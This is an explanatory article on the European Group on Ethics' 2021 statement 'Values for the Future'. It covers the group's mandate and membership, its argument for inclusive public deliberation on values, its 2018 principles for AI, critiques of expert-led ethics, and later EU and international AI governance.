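# "Values for the Future": the European Group on Ethics' 2021 statement on ethics in European and global governance

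## The European Group on Ethics and the origin of the statement

*Values for the Future: The Role of Ethics in European and Global Governance* is a short statement on what ethics should contribute to political decisions in Europe and beyond. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) published it on 9 June 2021. The EGE is an independent body of up to 15 experts that advises the European Commission, the European Union's executive, which proposes EU laws and oversees how member states apply them. The Commission does not have to follow the group's advice, and the statement has no legal force.

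Most of the work of the European Group on Ethics (EGE) concerns a particular technology or practice. The group's slides about itself, *EGE Presentation EASSH*, list animal cloning for food, nanomedicine, umbilical cord blood banking and doping in sport among its past subjects. The 2021 statement is unusual because its subject is ethics itself and what governments should do with it.

The EGE grew out of the Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology, which the Commission set up on 20 November 1991 under President Jacques Delors. On 16 December 1997 the Commission replaced the advisers with the EGE and widened the remit to all areas of science and technology. Biotechnology was to remain central to the new group's work, according to *Commission creates new Group for ethics, science and new technologies*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service.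 Markus Frischhut, a scholar of EU law in Innsbruck, counted 30 opinions up to 2019 when he compared the group's successive mandates in spring 2021. Over the same years the membership grew from six to fifteen.

### Who picks the members and who sets the agenda

When the statement came out, the group operated under Decision 2021/156, which the European Commission adopted on 9 February 2021 and has since amended. Under the 2021 version, the President of the Commission appoints the members, on a proposal from the commissioner whose department runs the group's secretariat. Candidates apply through a public call, and a three-person Identification Committee chosen by the same commissioner assesses them. Members serve terms of up to three years, compared with two and a half under the previous rules, and may serve no more than three terms. They receive expenses but no pay, and elect their own chair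 by simple majority.

Members sit in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest. Frischhut linked the emphasis on personal capacity to criticism in 2005 that some members were too close to the Catholic Church.

The biggest novelty of the 2021 Decision is that it has no end date. Earlier mandates ran for about five years each and then needed renewal. Frischhut called the indefinite period "clearly innovative", but added that the next Commission President could change it in any direction. The group was still active in June 2026, when it published an opinion on the place of nature in EU policymaking (ERA Portal Austria, *Experts urge EU to put ecological sustainability at heart of policymaking*, 2026).

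The group's place inside the Commission has changed more than its remit. From 2000 it belonged to a bureau of policy advisers that reported directly to the President. The 2016 rules attached it to the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation, which Frischhut found sensible given the subject matter but also something of a demotion. The 2021 Decision mostly refers to "the responsible Commission department", which he read as more flexible. The added flexibility may be slight, since Article 4(4) still places that department within Research and Innovation. Formally, the EGE still reports to the President and to the commissioners as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members of the European Group*.

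The EGE gives its advice as opinions or statements. An opinion must contain recommendations based on an overview of the relevant science and a thorough analysis of the ethical issues. The group sends each opinion to the President, the European Parliament and the Council (where the governments of the member states meet), and the Commission department organises a public round table on it. A statement is shorter, and the rules provide for one when advice is needed sooner than the group could adopt an opinion. A full opinion may follow later. The group seeks consensus on both opinions and statements. If it has to vote, a simple majority decides, and members who voted against or abstained may annex their reasons under their own names.

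*Values for the Future* is a statement, so the group did not have to survey the evidence or attach recommendations. It is less clear why the group chose this quicker form, because a text on the role of ethics in governance had no deadline that an opinion would have missed. The members may have found that a short text suited a general subject. The group does not seem to give much weight to the distinction between statements and opinions, since its own slides list the text under "Latest Opinions".

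On the choice of subjects the EGE is less free than the word "independent" suggests. It may propose work on its own initiative, through its chair, but Article 7(3) makes its whole work programme, including those proposals, subject to the agreement of the responsible department. Frischhut wrote that this wording "might sound like a veto right", while granting that it might not have been a big issue until then. He thought that an advisory body should be able to take up whatever its members consider important. For comparison he pointed to a draft report in the European Parliament on a different body, one that would police the conduct of EU politicians and officials, and which the drafters wanted to be able to open procedures by itself. (He had given the Parliament's rapporteur advice on that draft.)

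Frischhut's table comparing the two mandates shows that the 2016 rules already required the Commission's agreement to the work programme. The 2021 text only specifies which part of the Commission has to give it. Officials can keep an awkward question off the programme, and they set the terms and time limit for each request. But no article of the Decision gives them a say in what the group concludes, and the group's opinions and statements go on its website whether or not the Commission likes them. To make the EGE compliant, the Commission would have to rely on its choice of members and questions.

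### Values, ethics and law

The EGE works on questions of both ethics and law, and its members use terms from both fields. Values are what people or institutions treat as worth protecting or pursuing, such as dignity, solidarity or justice. Ethics is the reasoned examination of which values should guide action and how to weigh them when they conflict. Law consists of rules that public authorities can enforce, whether or not the reasoning behind them is good. In an epidemic, for example, a government may value both free movement and the safety of the sick. The law determines what the government may forbid, while ethics examines whether it should, for whom and for how long.

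The EU has written some of its values into law. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the EU's founding values, among them human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out specific rights, and Article 6 of the same treaty gives the Charter the same legal force as the treaties. The Charter's preamble, as quoted in *Institutions and Innovations of Value*, refers to "the indivisible, universal values of human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity".

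These texts bind the EGE more closely than they used to. Under the 2016 rules it was to promote ethical policymaking "with due regard to" the Charter; since 2021 it must do so "in accordance with" the Charter. In practice the change may be small, because the group already referred often to fundamental rights and common values in its opinions, as Frischhut observed. Still, the mandate limits what the group can advise. Its members can argue about what dignity requires when scientists edit a human embryo's genes, but they could hardly advise the Union, within their mandate, to give dignity up. They still have plenty to argue about, since neither list ranks its values or settles what each requires in a new case.

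### Publication and authorship

The statement was published twelve days after the group's five-year mandate of 2016 ran out, according to the date given in *Ethics advisors publish statement on values for the future* by LINO, a Lithuanian research liaison office. The new Decision applied from 28 May 2021, the day the old mandate ended, but the Commission did not announce the members who would serve under it until 26 January 2022, according to Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars. The statement was therefore the work of the outgoing group, whose 15 members had taken office in March 2017, when Jean-Claude Juncker was Commission President (European Commission, *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission*, 2017).

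Ursula von der Leyen held that post by 2021 and received the statement. TU Delft's *New EGE statement on ethics and governance for responsible future making* names Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at the university, as its rapporteur, the member who leads the drafting of a text for the group. He had also been sole rapporteur of the EGE's 2018 statement on artificial intelligence, as TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported. Knowing his role helps in tracing the statement's ideas, but the text belongs to the group, which adopted it.

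A Spanish law journal, the *Revista de Derecho y Genoma Humano* (Law and the Human Genome Review), reprinted the statement. The publisher's catalogue lists *Values for the Future* (2021) in number 55, pages 221 to 236, dated 27 December 2021. The reprint is not an outside endorsement, because the journal had ties to the EGE. The preceding issue of the *Revista de Derecho y Genoma Humano* (2021) lists Carlos María Romeo Casabona, a member of the EGE, as editor and Herman Nys, one of the group's two deputy chairs, as a member of the advisory board. That issue also carried the recommendations from the group's opinion on genome editing, so the journal seems to have reprinted EGE texts routinely.

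The Commission probably did not ask for the statement, though the evidence is thin. Neither the announcement in the European Commission's newsletter, *What's new on the EC's Research and Innovation website* (2021), nor TU Delft's notice mentions a request. Announcements tend to mention a request when there is one. The University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, for example, presents the group's 2023 opinion on democracy in the digital age as an answer to a request from von der Leyen. The omission from two short notices proves little, but it is consistent with the group having proposed the statement itself. Even then, the Commission must have agreed to it, because the 2016 and 2021 rules both required its agreement.

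The German ethicist Christiane Woopen chaired the group when it issued the statement. Readers often link the statement with Barbara Prainsack of the University of Vienna as if she had been chair, but she was a member at the time.

Woopen was almost certainly chair when the statement was issued. The programme of the German Ethics Council's *26th Forum of National Ethics Councils (NEC)* in November 2020 lists Woopen as chair, as does the membership list that accompanied the genome-editing opinion of 19 March 2021, less than three months before the statement. Prainsack and van den Hoven are on that list as ordinary members. The German research ministry (BMBF) profile *Professor Dr. Christiane Woopen, Ethics (DE)* dates Woopen's time as chair from 2017 to 2021. The programme in the Joint Research Centre's *Launch values and identities* (2021) still listed Prainsack as a member in November 2021.

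Prainsack stayed on in the next group, which the Commission appointed for three years (EU Reporter, 2022). She chaired this later group, which first met on 23 February 2022, according to EU Monitor's *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (High Level)*. The two groups are easy to confuse because she served on both and the later one also wrote about democracy and values.

### The crises behind it

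The statement came out in the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The EGE had already published on the pandemic three times in 2020, but this statement took a wider view. In the introductory passage reproduced in LINO's *Values for the Future* (2021), the group wrote of challenges that had built up over decades, from climate change to the pandemic. The Commission's announcement also lists migration among the crises the group had in mind.

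The members worried most about politics. They singled out shifts towards authoritarian and populist government, and "democratic backsliding", in which a country's elected leaders weaken the courts, the press or the elections that could hold them to account. They blamed "problematic use of social media" for making these trends worse, a fairly cautious charge that leaves the original causes open. They also said that the trends had reached Europe, though in this passage they named no country.

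"Values for the Future" describes fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, ethics and values as the foundations of the European project, and of any international order that does not rest on gross inequality and exploitation. The list mixes things that the definitions above keep apart. Democracy and the rule of law are themselves among the EU founding values, and ethics is the activity of examining values, so it is an odd item to set beside them. But the members' point was that these foundations make the solutions Europe and the world find for their problems legitimate. If that is right, a government that handles a pandemic or a wave of migration efficiently but overrides people's rights has failed at part of the task.

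The group supported its case by citing von der Leyen, to whom it was writing. She had described upholding a strong democracy in Europe as "a question of legitimacy and trust" and had warned that European democracy faced challenges from outside and from within.

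## The statement's argument and its values for digital technology and AI

*Values for the Future* starts with a claim about everything people do and ends with one about how Europe should decide its future. The argument has five steps:

1. Values shape every human intervention in the world, "consciously or unconsciously, explicitly or implicitly". The wording comes from LINO's summary of the statement.
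2. People who do not examine their values still act on them. This step is a reconstruction, and the next one does not follow without it.
3. Ethics should therefore be "more ambitious and proactive". The phrase is the summary's, but the "therefore" is reconstruction.
4. Fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, ethics and values "provide legitimacy" to the solutions that Europe and the world develop. These are the group's own words, from the opening passage on LINO's site.
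5. Only "a profoundly inclusive deliberation on values" can ensure a future that is shared, egalitarian and sustainable. This is the summary again, and TU Delft used almost the same sentence in its notice.

Inclusive deliberation here means public reasoning about values in which the people affected take part, and not only experts and officials.

### Hidden values

The opening claim is hard to deny, but it is of little use if it means only that anyone who acts prefers one result to another. In that sense, values shape the resurfacing of a road as much as a law on embryo research. The claim is more useful where a value judgement looks like a measurement.

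The group's own genome-editing opinion, whose recommendations the *Revista de Derecho y Genoma Humano* printed, is a good example. In it, the members objected to debates that focus on whether the technique is "safe enough". Researchers can measure how often an editing tool cuts DNA in the wrong place, and a regulator can set a limit. But a regulator who approves everything under the limit has also decided that only safety matters, which measurements can't settle. The members wanted people to ask as well whether the editing is necessary, whether it is acceptable, and under what conditions. They accepted that familiar distinctions, such as the one between therapy and enhancement, are useful in practice, but wanted people to keep checking that they fit.

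Leaving values unexamined does not remove them, but that doesn't mean every choice deserves an ethical review. Governments make thousands of decisions a week, and the argument includes no rule for choosing which ones to review. The word "proactive" helps a little because it points to early review, and changing a plan is usually cheaper before anyone has built or bought anything. This emphasis may reflect the influence of the rapporteur, van den Hoven, who in 2018 was scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute, according to TU Delft. Design for values holds that engineers should build moral values into a technology from the start.

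### From values to public deliberation

The argument for public deliberation needs a further premise about democratic legitimacy: people who have to live under a policy should have a say in the values behind it. Without that premise, a minister could agree that values shape every policy and conclude that she needs better ethicists or judges rather than public deliberation.

The members offer something close to this when they list democracy among the things that make solutions legitimate, but they support the claim only by quoting von der Leyen. That may be enough inside the EU, whose treaties already commit it to democracy. It is less useful for the "global governance" in the title, because it gives a government that rejects democracy no reason to change its mind.

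Even if the premise is accepted, it is not obvious what more deliberation would add, since EU countries have elected parliaments that argue about values all the time. The best reply, again a reconstruction, is that an election combines hundreds of questions into one vote. Hardly anyone bases their vote on how a hospital ranks its patients, so those patients need some other way to be heard.

The genome-editing opinion suggests what the same 15 members had in mind. They asked for deliberation "open to everyone", with many kinds of expertise, and mentioned citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public (usually chosen by lot) hear evidence and debate a question. They also recommended that nobody apply genome editing without a general agreement reached through informed global dialogue. If governments held all their policies to that standard, very little would pass, and a minority could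 block almost anything by refusing to agree.

Aiming for agreement can also obscure why people disagree. In April 2021 the Commission published a study on newer methods of altering genes, and its consultation revealed a split over whether to keep the existing law or adapt it. *Restore politics in societal debates on new genomic techniques* calls the split predictable, and argues that consultations often pursue a "shared vision" without exploring the values behind each side's position. This criticism applies only partly to the EGE, which asked for pluralistic deliberation. But the EGE also wanted to strive for consensus, and in the summary of its 2021 statement it promises a "shared" future. It eventually has to explain what happens when people still disagree after deliberating.

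People in a democracy usually vote, and the losers may then need protection from the winners. Courts provide some of it, which is one reason to think the "only" in the summary is too strong. In 1976 the European Court of Justice let Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian flight attendant, rely directly on the treaty's rule of equal pay for men and women, which member states had been slow to apply. That made Europe more egalitarian without an assembly of citizens. Courts can also promote sustainability. On 29 April 2021, six weeks before the EGE's statement, Germany's Constitutional Court published a ruling that the country's climate law did too little to plan emission cuts after 2030, and told parliament to fix it.

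The claim is most plausible for "shared", because a future that judges impose may be fair and green, but the public will have had little part in making it. "Ensure" is also too strong, since an assembly open to everyone can still vote for high emissions or treat a minority badly.

The opening passage lists fundamental rights and the rule of law alongside democracy as foundations, so the members can hardly have meant deliberation to replace the courts. They probably meant that Europe needs both inclusive deliberation and rights that no deliberation may override, a claim that is much less striking than the summary's sentence but easier to defend.

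### A worked example: ranking patients

A hypothetical case illustrates the scope of the argument. A hospital has one free place in a follow-up care programme, and an algorithm ranks the eligible patients. Doctors score each patient's medical need from 0 to 10.

| Patient | Need | Expected spending | Rank by need | Rank by spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2,000 euros | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5,000 euros | 2 | 1 |

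If the algorithm ranks by expected spending, B gets the place although A is sicker. A may cost less for a bad reason, such as living too far from the hospital or being unable to take time off work to come in often. Something similar happened with a widely used American algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them.

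The argument is useful here because the choice to predict spending was a value judgement, whether or not anyone noticed. Somebody may have made that choice because billing records were easy to get. More accurate predictions would not help, since the algorithm could predict both patients' costs exactly and still rank B first.

The argument doesn't settle which ranking the hospital should use. A hospital that wants to do the most good with its one place could still reasonably choose B, even though need seems the obvious replacement. It would do so if follow-up care would lower A's need by one point and B's by three.

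There is a case even for giving places to the patients with the highest expected spending. Suppose a place costs 500 euros and prevents 40% of a patient's expected spending. Giving it to B avoids 2,000 euros of spending, a net saving of 1,500 euros. Giving it to A avoids 800 euros, a net saving of 300. The net saving from B's place would pay for three more places, and A could have one of them, but only if the hospital puts the savings back into the programme.

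Inclusive deliberation would involve patients, nurses and the people who pay for health care in choosing between these rules, and they might well disagree. EU law would exclude some options, such as a ranking that disadvantages an ethnic minority without good justification, but it could allow both ranking by need and ranking by benefit.

### Dignity, solidarity and justice

The opening passage offers the hospital little further guidance because it mentions neither dignity nor justice. The closest it comes to justice is rejecting an international order built on "grave inequalities and exploitation", a minimum standard that would still allow plenty of ordinary inequality. The "egalitarian" future in the summary sounds far more demanding. It is hard to tell from either one how much equality the members wanted.

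The passage also lists the foundations of the European project as if they never conflicted, though they sometimes do. In April 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, upheld Czech rules under which unvaccinated children could lose their nursery places and their parents could be fined. The families relied on their right to private life, while the judges gave weight to social solidarity with children whom vaccines cannot protect directly.

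In cases of this kind, the EU's Charter requires any limit on a Charter right to have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. These conditions rule out the worst answers, but someone still has to weigh the competing considerations. The group's own remedy, as far as the summary shows, is a process of inclusive deliberation.

The members mention solidarity by name when they count Europe among the world's most ambitious projects of "cooperation, solidarity and liberty", but they do not explain the word there.

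One of them had a much more exact idea of it. Prainsack and Alena Buyx, a German medical ethicist, define solidarity in their own work as a commitment, which people put into practice, to carry costs in order to help others whom they see as similar to themselves in some relevant respect. The costs can be money, but also time or emotional effort. Prainsack and Buyx distinguish three levels:

- One person helps another, as when someone does the shopping for a neighbour with flu.
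- Helping becomes normal practice within a group, for example among patients with the same disease who run a support line.
- Laws or contracts make the help binding, as in tax-funded health care.

The opening passage presents "solidarity" as an ideal of the European project. It does not say who bears which burdens for whom, so it does not use the word in this sense. At most, the solidarity it describes belongs to the level of laws and institutions.

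The vaguer usage is easy to abuse. In *Values in challenging times*, a comment on a later EGE statement, Prainsack, Patrão Neves and colleagues (2023) complained that governments too often appeal to solidarity as a token gesture. During the pandemic, officials asked citizens to practise it while failing to support people who were struggling or to secure a fair global distribution of vaccines. The complaint makes most sense if solidarity means taking on burdens, since the officials appealed to it but left the burdens to others.

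The comment's other objection is that political leaders have also used solidarity for nationalistic and racist goals. This is harder to answer using the definition, because a nationalist who makes sacrifices only for his compatriots is making them for people he sees as similar, and so seems to meet the definition. Objecting to him requires another value, such as justice or equal dignity, to decide which similarities should count.

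### The 2018 statement on artificial intelligence

The opening passage mentions digital technology only in a phrase about social media, and it does not mention AI. The group had set out its values for AI three years earlier, in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018). The title puts "autonomous" in quotation marks because the members held that only people can be autonomous in the moral sense, since only people can set rules for themselves.

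They described the existing efforts on the ethics of AI as "a patchwork of disparate initiatives" and called for a wide and inclusive dialogue about the values around which people want to organise society. They also gave the dialogue something to start from. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) quotes their phrase for it, "a set of basic principles and democratic prerequisites", which they drew from the EU treaties and the Charter. There are nine:

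- human dignity
- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
- democracy
- the rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

The members attached fairly concrete demands to some of these values. Under dignity, they wanted limits on how algorithms classify people, especially people who do not know it is happening. Under justice, they wanted developers to find and neutralise discriminatory bias in their data as early as possible. Both demands would help patient A in the invented hospital, by bringing the ranking into the open and prompting someone to check why A's past spending was so low. They would not settle whether need or benefit should come first.

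The members also raised the possibility of new rights. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) highlights a "right to meaningful human contact" and a right not to be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged. The right against profiling would be awkward in a hospital, because ranking patients by need involves profiling them just as ranking them by spending does. If A refuses to let the algorithm score her, she may lose her chance of the place. According to the survey, the group also saw the lack of coordinated, overarching rules for AI in the EU as a possible blind spot.

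The outcome of the call for public dialogue is not very encouraging for the 2021 statement's argument. TU Delft had announced the 2018 statement as the cornerstone of guidelines on AI ethics, to be developed with the European AI Alliance, a forum for open discussion. A group of 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry finalised the guidelines, which came out in April 2019. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the process and its result "ethics washing", meaning ethical talk that serves as cover for avoiding real constraints, though he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. Outsiders could take part in discussions through the Alliance, but this was far from deliberation open to everyone.

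The 2021 statement mainly broadens the 2018 one, extending its call for inclusive deliberation from AI and robotics to the future in general. It also adds the warning about democratic backsliding, which matters to the proposal because people cannot deliberate freely without a free press. For someone designing an AI system, though, the 2018 statement is probably more useful, because it has principles to check the design against.

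## Proposals for European and international governance, and what followed

### What the group asked for

The group's 2021 proposals were general. According to LINO's summary, it called for a more ambitious and proactive ethics and stressed the close links between ethics and participatory governance, in which the public takes part in decisions. The summary does not name an institution to carry this out, or give a budget or date.

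The EGE has made much more specific recommendations. Annabelle Littoz-Monnet's *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance* quotes one from the group's 2007 opinion on nanomedicine, the medical use of materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. The group called for a European network on nanotechnology ethics, funded by the Commission from the research programme then running. A few years later, it would be much easier to check whether that network existed than whether ethics had become more proactive.

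The international proposals are even vaguer. Neither the summary nor the opening passage on LINO's site mentions a treaty or international body that might bring about the fairer international order the members invoke. The Commission is the natural addressee of the statement.

"Proactive" has at least one practical meaning, which is asking for ethical advice before drafting a law. On AI that moment had passed, because the Commission had proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, seven weeks before the statement. (The group's own AI statement of 2018 had come in good time.)

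### Littoz-Monnet's objection

Earlier advice would not reassure Littoz-Monnet, a political scientist in Geneva. She argues that EU officials bring in ethics experts early to stop a public argument from starting. In what she calls depoliticisation, officials treat a conflict over values as a matter for specialists, and the public loses the chance to dispute it.

Part of her explanation is the way ethicists reason. Professional bioethics developed in the United States in the 1970s around a short list of principles, such as respect for persons, doing good and distributing benefits fairly. Experts who share those principles disagree less, and their conclusions sound objective.

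The EGE meets in private. Its members include philosophers, lawyers and theologians as well as scientists, which lets officials claim to have consulted widely, but none of them represents patients, consumers or workers. Civil society groups attend only the occasional round tables that the EGE organises.

Littoz-Monnet's main evidence comes from nanotechnology. After Bill Clinton launched a large American research programme in 2000, the Commission wanted Europe to compete under existing rules. Others thought those rules inadequate. Britain's Royal Society concluded in 2004 that regulators should treat nanoparticles as new substances, and in 2006 Friends of the Earth asked for a halt to sales of nanoproducts until researchers had studied their safety. Commission officials remembered the protests against genetically modified crops in the 1990s, and one told Littoz-Monnet that the Commission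 had hired him "to prevent another GM story".

José Manuel Barroso, then Commission President, asked the EGE for an opinion on nanomedicine. The group treated safety as a question of proper risk assessment and proposed better testing within existing structures. It suggested that ethicists do more work on questions such as consent and human enhancement. In 2008 the Commission concluded that existing law covered the risks "to a large extent". Products containing nanoparticles, from toothpaste to children's sweets, went on sale with little public debate. A Commission adviser described the approach to public concerns as "not to counter them, but to pre-empt and incorporate them".

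These interviews are good evidence of what officials hoped for, but weaker evidence that the plan worked or that the ethicists made the difference. The group may have recommended working within the existing structures simply because its members thought them adequate. If the Commission meant the EGE to keep politicians away from the subject, they stayed away for only about two years. In April 2009 the European Parliament, acting on a report by the Swedish Green Carl Schlyter, rejected the Commission's view of existing law. That November the EU adopted a cosmetics regulation that requires manufacturers to mark nanomaterials in the list of ingredients.

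Littoz-Monnet's objection still holds, because it does not depend on the ethicists acting in bad faith or reaching bad conclusions. Even if they get everything right, a commissioner who can cite their opinion has less reason to ask anyone else, and citizens who disagree end up arguing against "ethics" rather than against a policy.

A call for participation does not change that by itself. The Commission described its approach to nanotechnology as anticipatory and inclusive, terms close to those in the 2021 statement. In practice, the Commission mostly included ethics specialists, companies and scientists.

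### Can an expert group answer it?

Littoz-Monnet and the EGE nearly agree on the remedy. She welcomes ethical reflection as such and wants decisions to substantially involve the people most directly affected: consumers, patients, factory workers, and the engineers who make the new products. The EGE similarly calls for inclusive deliberation.

The Group's record is also more mixed than the nanomedicine case suggests. It left safety to the risk assessors in 2007, but in its 2021 opinion on genome editing it rejected safety as the sole basis for a decision.

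Jana Mišić (2021), in *Ethics and governance in the digital age*, offers a more general defence. She discusses neither the EGE nor Littoz-Monnet, but she answers the charge that ethics is superficial and depoliticising by arguing that technologies already contain value judgements and that ethics makes them explicit. One of her examples is Amazon's face-recognition software, which matched 28 members of the US Congress, disproportionately people of colour, with police mugshots. A company can comply with the law without settling whether its product is good for society.

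Mišić recommends "anticipatory ethics", which combines ethical analysis with forecasting and public engagement. For AI, analysts would examine the risks of the technology in general, then of the particular algorithm, then of its use in a particular place. They would look for "soft" effects, such as those on relationships or identity, as well as effects that regulators can measure. Their advice would then fit the case better than a list of principles does.

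This is a good answer to the complaint that ethics hides values, but a poorer one to the complaint about who takes part. In Mišić's sequence, the ethicists identify and weigh the issues first, and engage policymakers and other stakeholders in the final stage, after they have decided which questions matter. She includes participatory deliberation among eight available methods, but a commissioner short of time could choose expert consultation instead.

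An appointed group can only partly answer the objection by recommending participation. It can at least stop presenting conflicts over values as settled. It could describe the options it rejected, and its members could use their right to publish dissents, which Littoz-Monnet found they rarely do.

The group seems to have had disagreements it could have published. A former member, apparently the Maltese theologian Emmanuel Agius, recalled in Light of Truth's *The Language of Authority Must Transform Itself into a Language of Synodality* that "we disagreed on many issues, yet we struggled to find a consensus". He meant it as praise, and people who learn from each other may well give better advice, but readers who see only the consensus cannot respond to the disagreements behind it.

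The group can do little to open up the closed policy process, because its members cannot give a citizens' assembly any power or make the Commission answer one. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe, which opened in May 2021, included panels of 800 randomly selected citizens, and the Commission has since held smaller panels on subjects such as food waste and virtual worlds. The Conference opened a month before the statement came out, so it cannot have been a response to it, and all these panels were advisory. A stricter test would be whether the Commission asks citizens about an issue before it asks the EGE, and publicly explains why when it rejects the citizens' answer.

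### Ethics dialogues with citizens

The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has tried out a way of involving citizens earlier. *When values are in dispute* (2025) describes "ethics dialogues", which its authors developed over ten years in response to expert-led ethics frameworks. The dialogues cover wearable health sensors, automated vehicles and AI.

For each of the three technologies, the authors first describe the values implicit in the promises made for it. They then report how citizens discussed those values in structured conversations about the technology's intended and actual uses, its supposed benefits and the way of life it would encourage. They conclude that inviting citizens to talk led them, in each case, to think critically about the values embedded in the technology.

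The vehicle case is the most informative. It very probably draws on the Joint Research Centre's *A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises*, which reports on seven focus groups and one "world café" (small-group discussions in which participants move between tables) held in three EU countries in 2019.

When the researchers asked about self-driving cars, the participants talked a good deal about cities. Most of the alternatives they proposed put walking and cycling first and made it easier to combine different kinds of transport. The participants also worried about how automation would affect jobs. The researchers thought that the Commission's 2018 mobility strategy had not adequately taken such concerns into account.

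An expert group that the Commission had appointed on the ethics of these vehicles made 20 recommendations in 2020 on matters such as road safety, data and responsibility. The citizens were more willing than this group to question whether the vehicles were the right solution, which the group largely assumed.

The AI case came from a project on the future of government. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran it for the Commission's digital department from October 2017 to November 2019, according to the EU Policy Lab's *The Future of Government 2030+* (2023). The JRC's *A Citizen Centric Perspective on New Government Models* reports that more than 150 citizens took part, alongside civil society organisations and others. The project used speculative design, in which people discuss invented future products and institutions. People's reactions to an imagined system may not predict how they would judge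 a real one that had just rejected their benefit claim.

An earlier JRC study on sensors shows how much outside scrutiny can find even without a citizens' panel. Vesnic-Alujevic, Guimaraes Pereira and Breitegger (2019), in *Wearable Sensors*, tried to trace the Commission's claims about digital health care to their sources and found that many had none. In one case the Commission had cited a 2010 report on EU citizenship to support a claim that telemedicine helps people in remote areas, a subject the report does not discuss. They also asked 20 people for interviews. Nine people from policy, academia, the media and NGOs agreed, but nobody from industry did. The interviewees were insiders and activists, so the interviews are not evidence about deliberation among ordinary citizens.

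The dialogues are modest evidence for it. Their main finding is that people thought critically about values when researchers invited them to. The article's abstract mentions no comparison with people who had only read about the technology, and no change in policy. The people who ran the dialogues also assessed them. The article seems to belong to a special issue of the journal *Futures* whose editorial, *Reflections on post-normal science and ethics* (2025), presents the collection as advocating a more inclusive approach to science and policy, so its editors were probably sympathetic. People who choose to spend an evening discussing self-driving cars may also differ from those who don't.

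Still, citizens raised questions that official accounts of the technology had left out, which supports Littoz-Monnet's remedy as much as the EGE's. The focus groups don't show whether deliberation leads to a shared future, because participants never had to make a binding decision or accept one that went against them.

### The later texts and the question of influence

Several ideas from 2021 reappeared in the group's later work. Its October 2022 statement on crisis management again held that moral values inevitably shape all public policies, and this time explained why governments should make those values explicit. Prainsack and colleagues wrote that the public can then scrutinise the values, and that opponents cannot later defeat a policy by invoking a value nobody had considered. The group also wanted authorities to let people from as many groups as possible share their experiences and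 perceptions, which is less than giving them a part in the decision.

The European Group on Ethics' *Opinion on democracy in the digital age* (2023) greatly expanded on the 2021 phrase about social media. The group now worried about harmful information, algorithmic surveillance, manipulation, foreign interference and the spread of large technology companies into public services. It allowed that digital technology might not be the only thing weakening democratic institutions.

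The European Group on Ethics' *Defending democracy in Europe* (2024) took up populism and participation again. According to the ERA Portal Austria's *Ethics Group issues new Statement on defending democracy and its values* (2024), the members rejected the idea that democracy consists only of elections and described democracy as a rich set of practices.

The June 2026 opinion, *Valuing Nature*, applies the claim about hidden values to the environment. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *How much do we value nature*, the way people value nature affects which ecological harms they accept and which trade-offs they consider justified. This time the group made a concrete proposal, urging the EU to establish a legal right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, as ERA Portal Austria reported.

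These similarities are not evidence that the 2021 statement influenced anyone outside the group. They may not even show much influence inside it, since van den Hoven, Prainsack and Herman Nys were members of both the group that wrote the statement and the group that wrote its successor in 2022, and they may have kept the same views.

Uptake is clearer for a later statement by the group, which Dubravka Šuica, the Commission's vice-president for democracy, praised in June 2024 in the European Commission's *Strengthening European Democracy* (2024). She believed it highlighted the most pressing threats to democracy and the most effective strategies against them, and she took up its recommendation of a stronger and more pluralistic "civic space". But she had requested that statement herself, and her praise is not evidence that the 2021 statement was taken up. TU Delft's report that the group delivered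 the 2021 statement to von der Leyen shows only that she received it. Evidence of uptake would have to be something like a Commission or Parliament document that cites it, and preferably also an official who can say what changed as a result.

The EU is also funding more support for the group through SAEGE, a project under its research programme. According to CORDIS, SAEGE will provide the EGE with expert consultations and literature reviews, and set up an advisory network of "diverse stakeholders" and a system that searches digital trends for emerging ethical problems. The search system fits the idea of a proactive ethics. The network could partly answer Littoz-Monnet's criticism if it includes patients and factory workers, but it will add to the problem she describes if its members are mostly specialists.

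### AI ethics beyond the EU

Governments have agreed on a fair amount about the ethics of AI since 2021, at least on paper. In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation. Among other things, it says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. A Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, open for signature since September 2024, is legally binding on the countries that ratify it.

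Europe's national ethics councils have meanwhile turned to sovereignty. In November 2025 they called it an ethical imperative for Europe to develop and sustain its own digital technology, as well as regulating what others make. Their next declaration, *Towards a Sovereign European Union of Values and Trustworthy Innovation* (2026), demands transparency and accountability and expresses the hope that the EU can serve as a "global model". This is a smaller ambition than global governance, because other countries are free to ignore a model. The councils also supported public engagement to help people understand digital technologies and "actively shape their use". The deliberation on values that the EGE proposed in 2021 would also cover whether to adopt a technology at all.

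UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to go further and develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).
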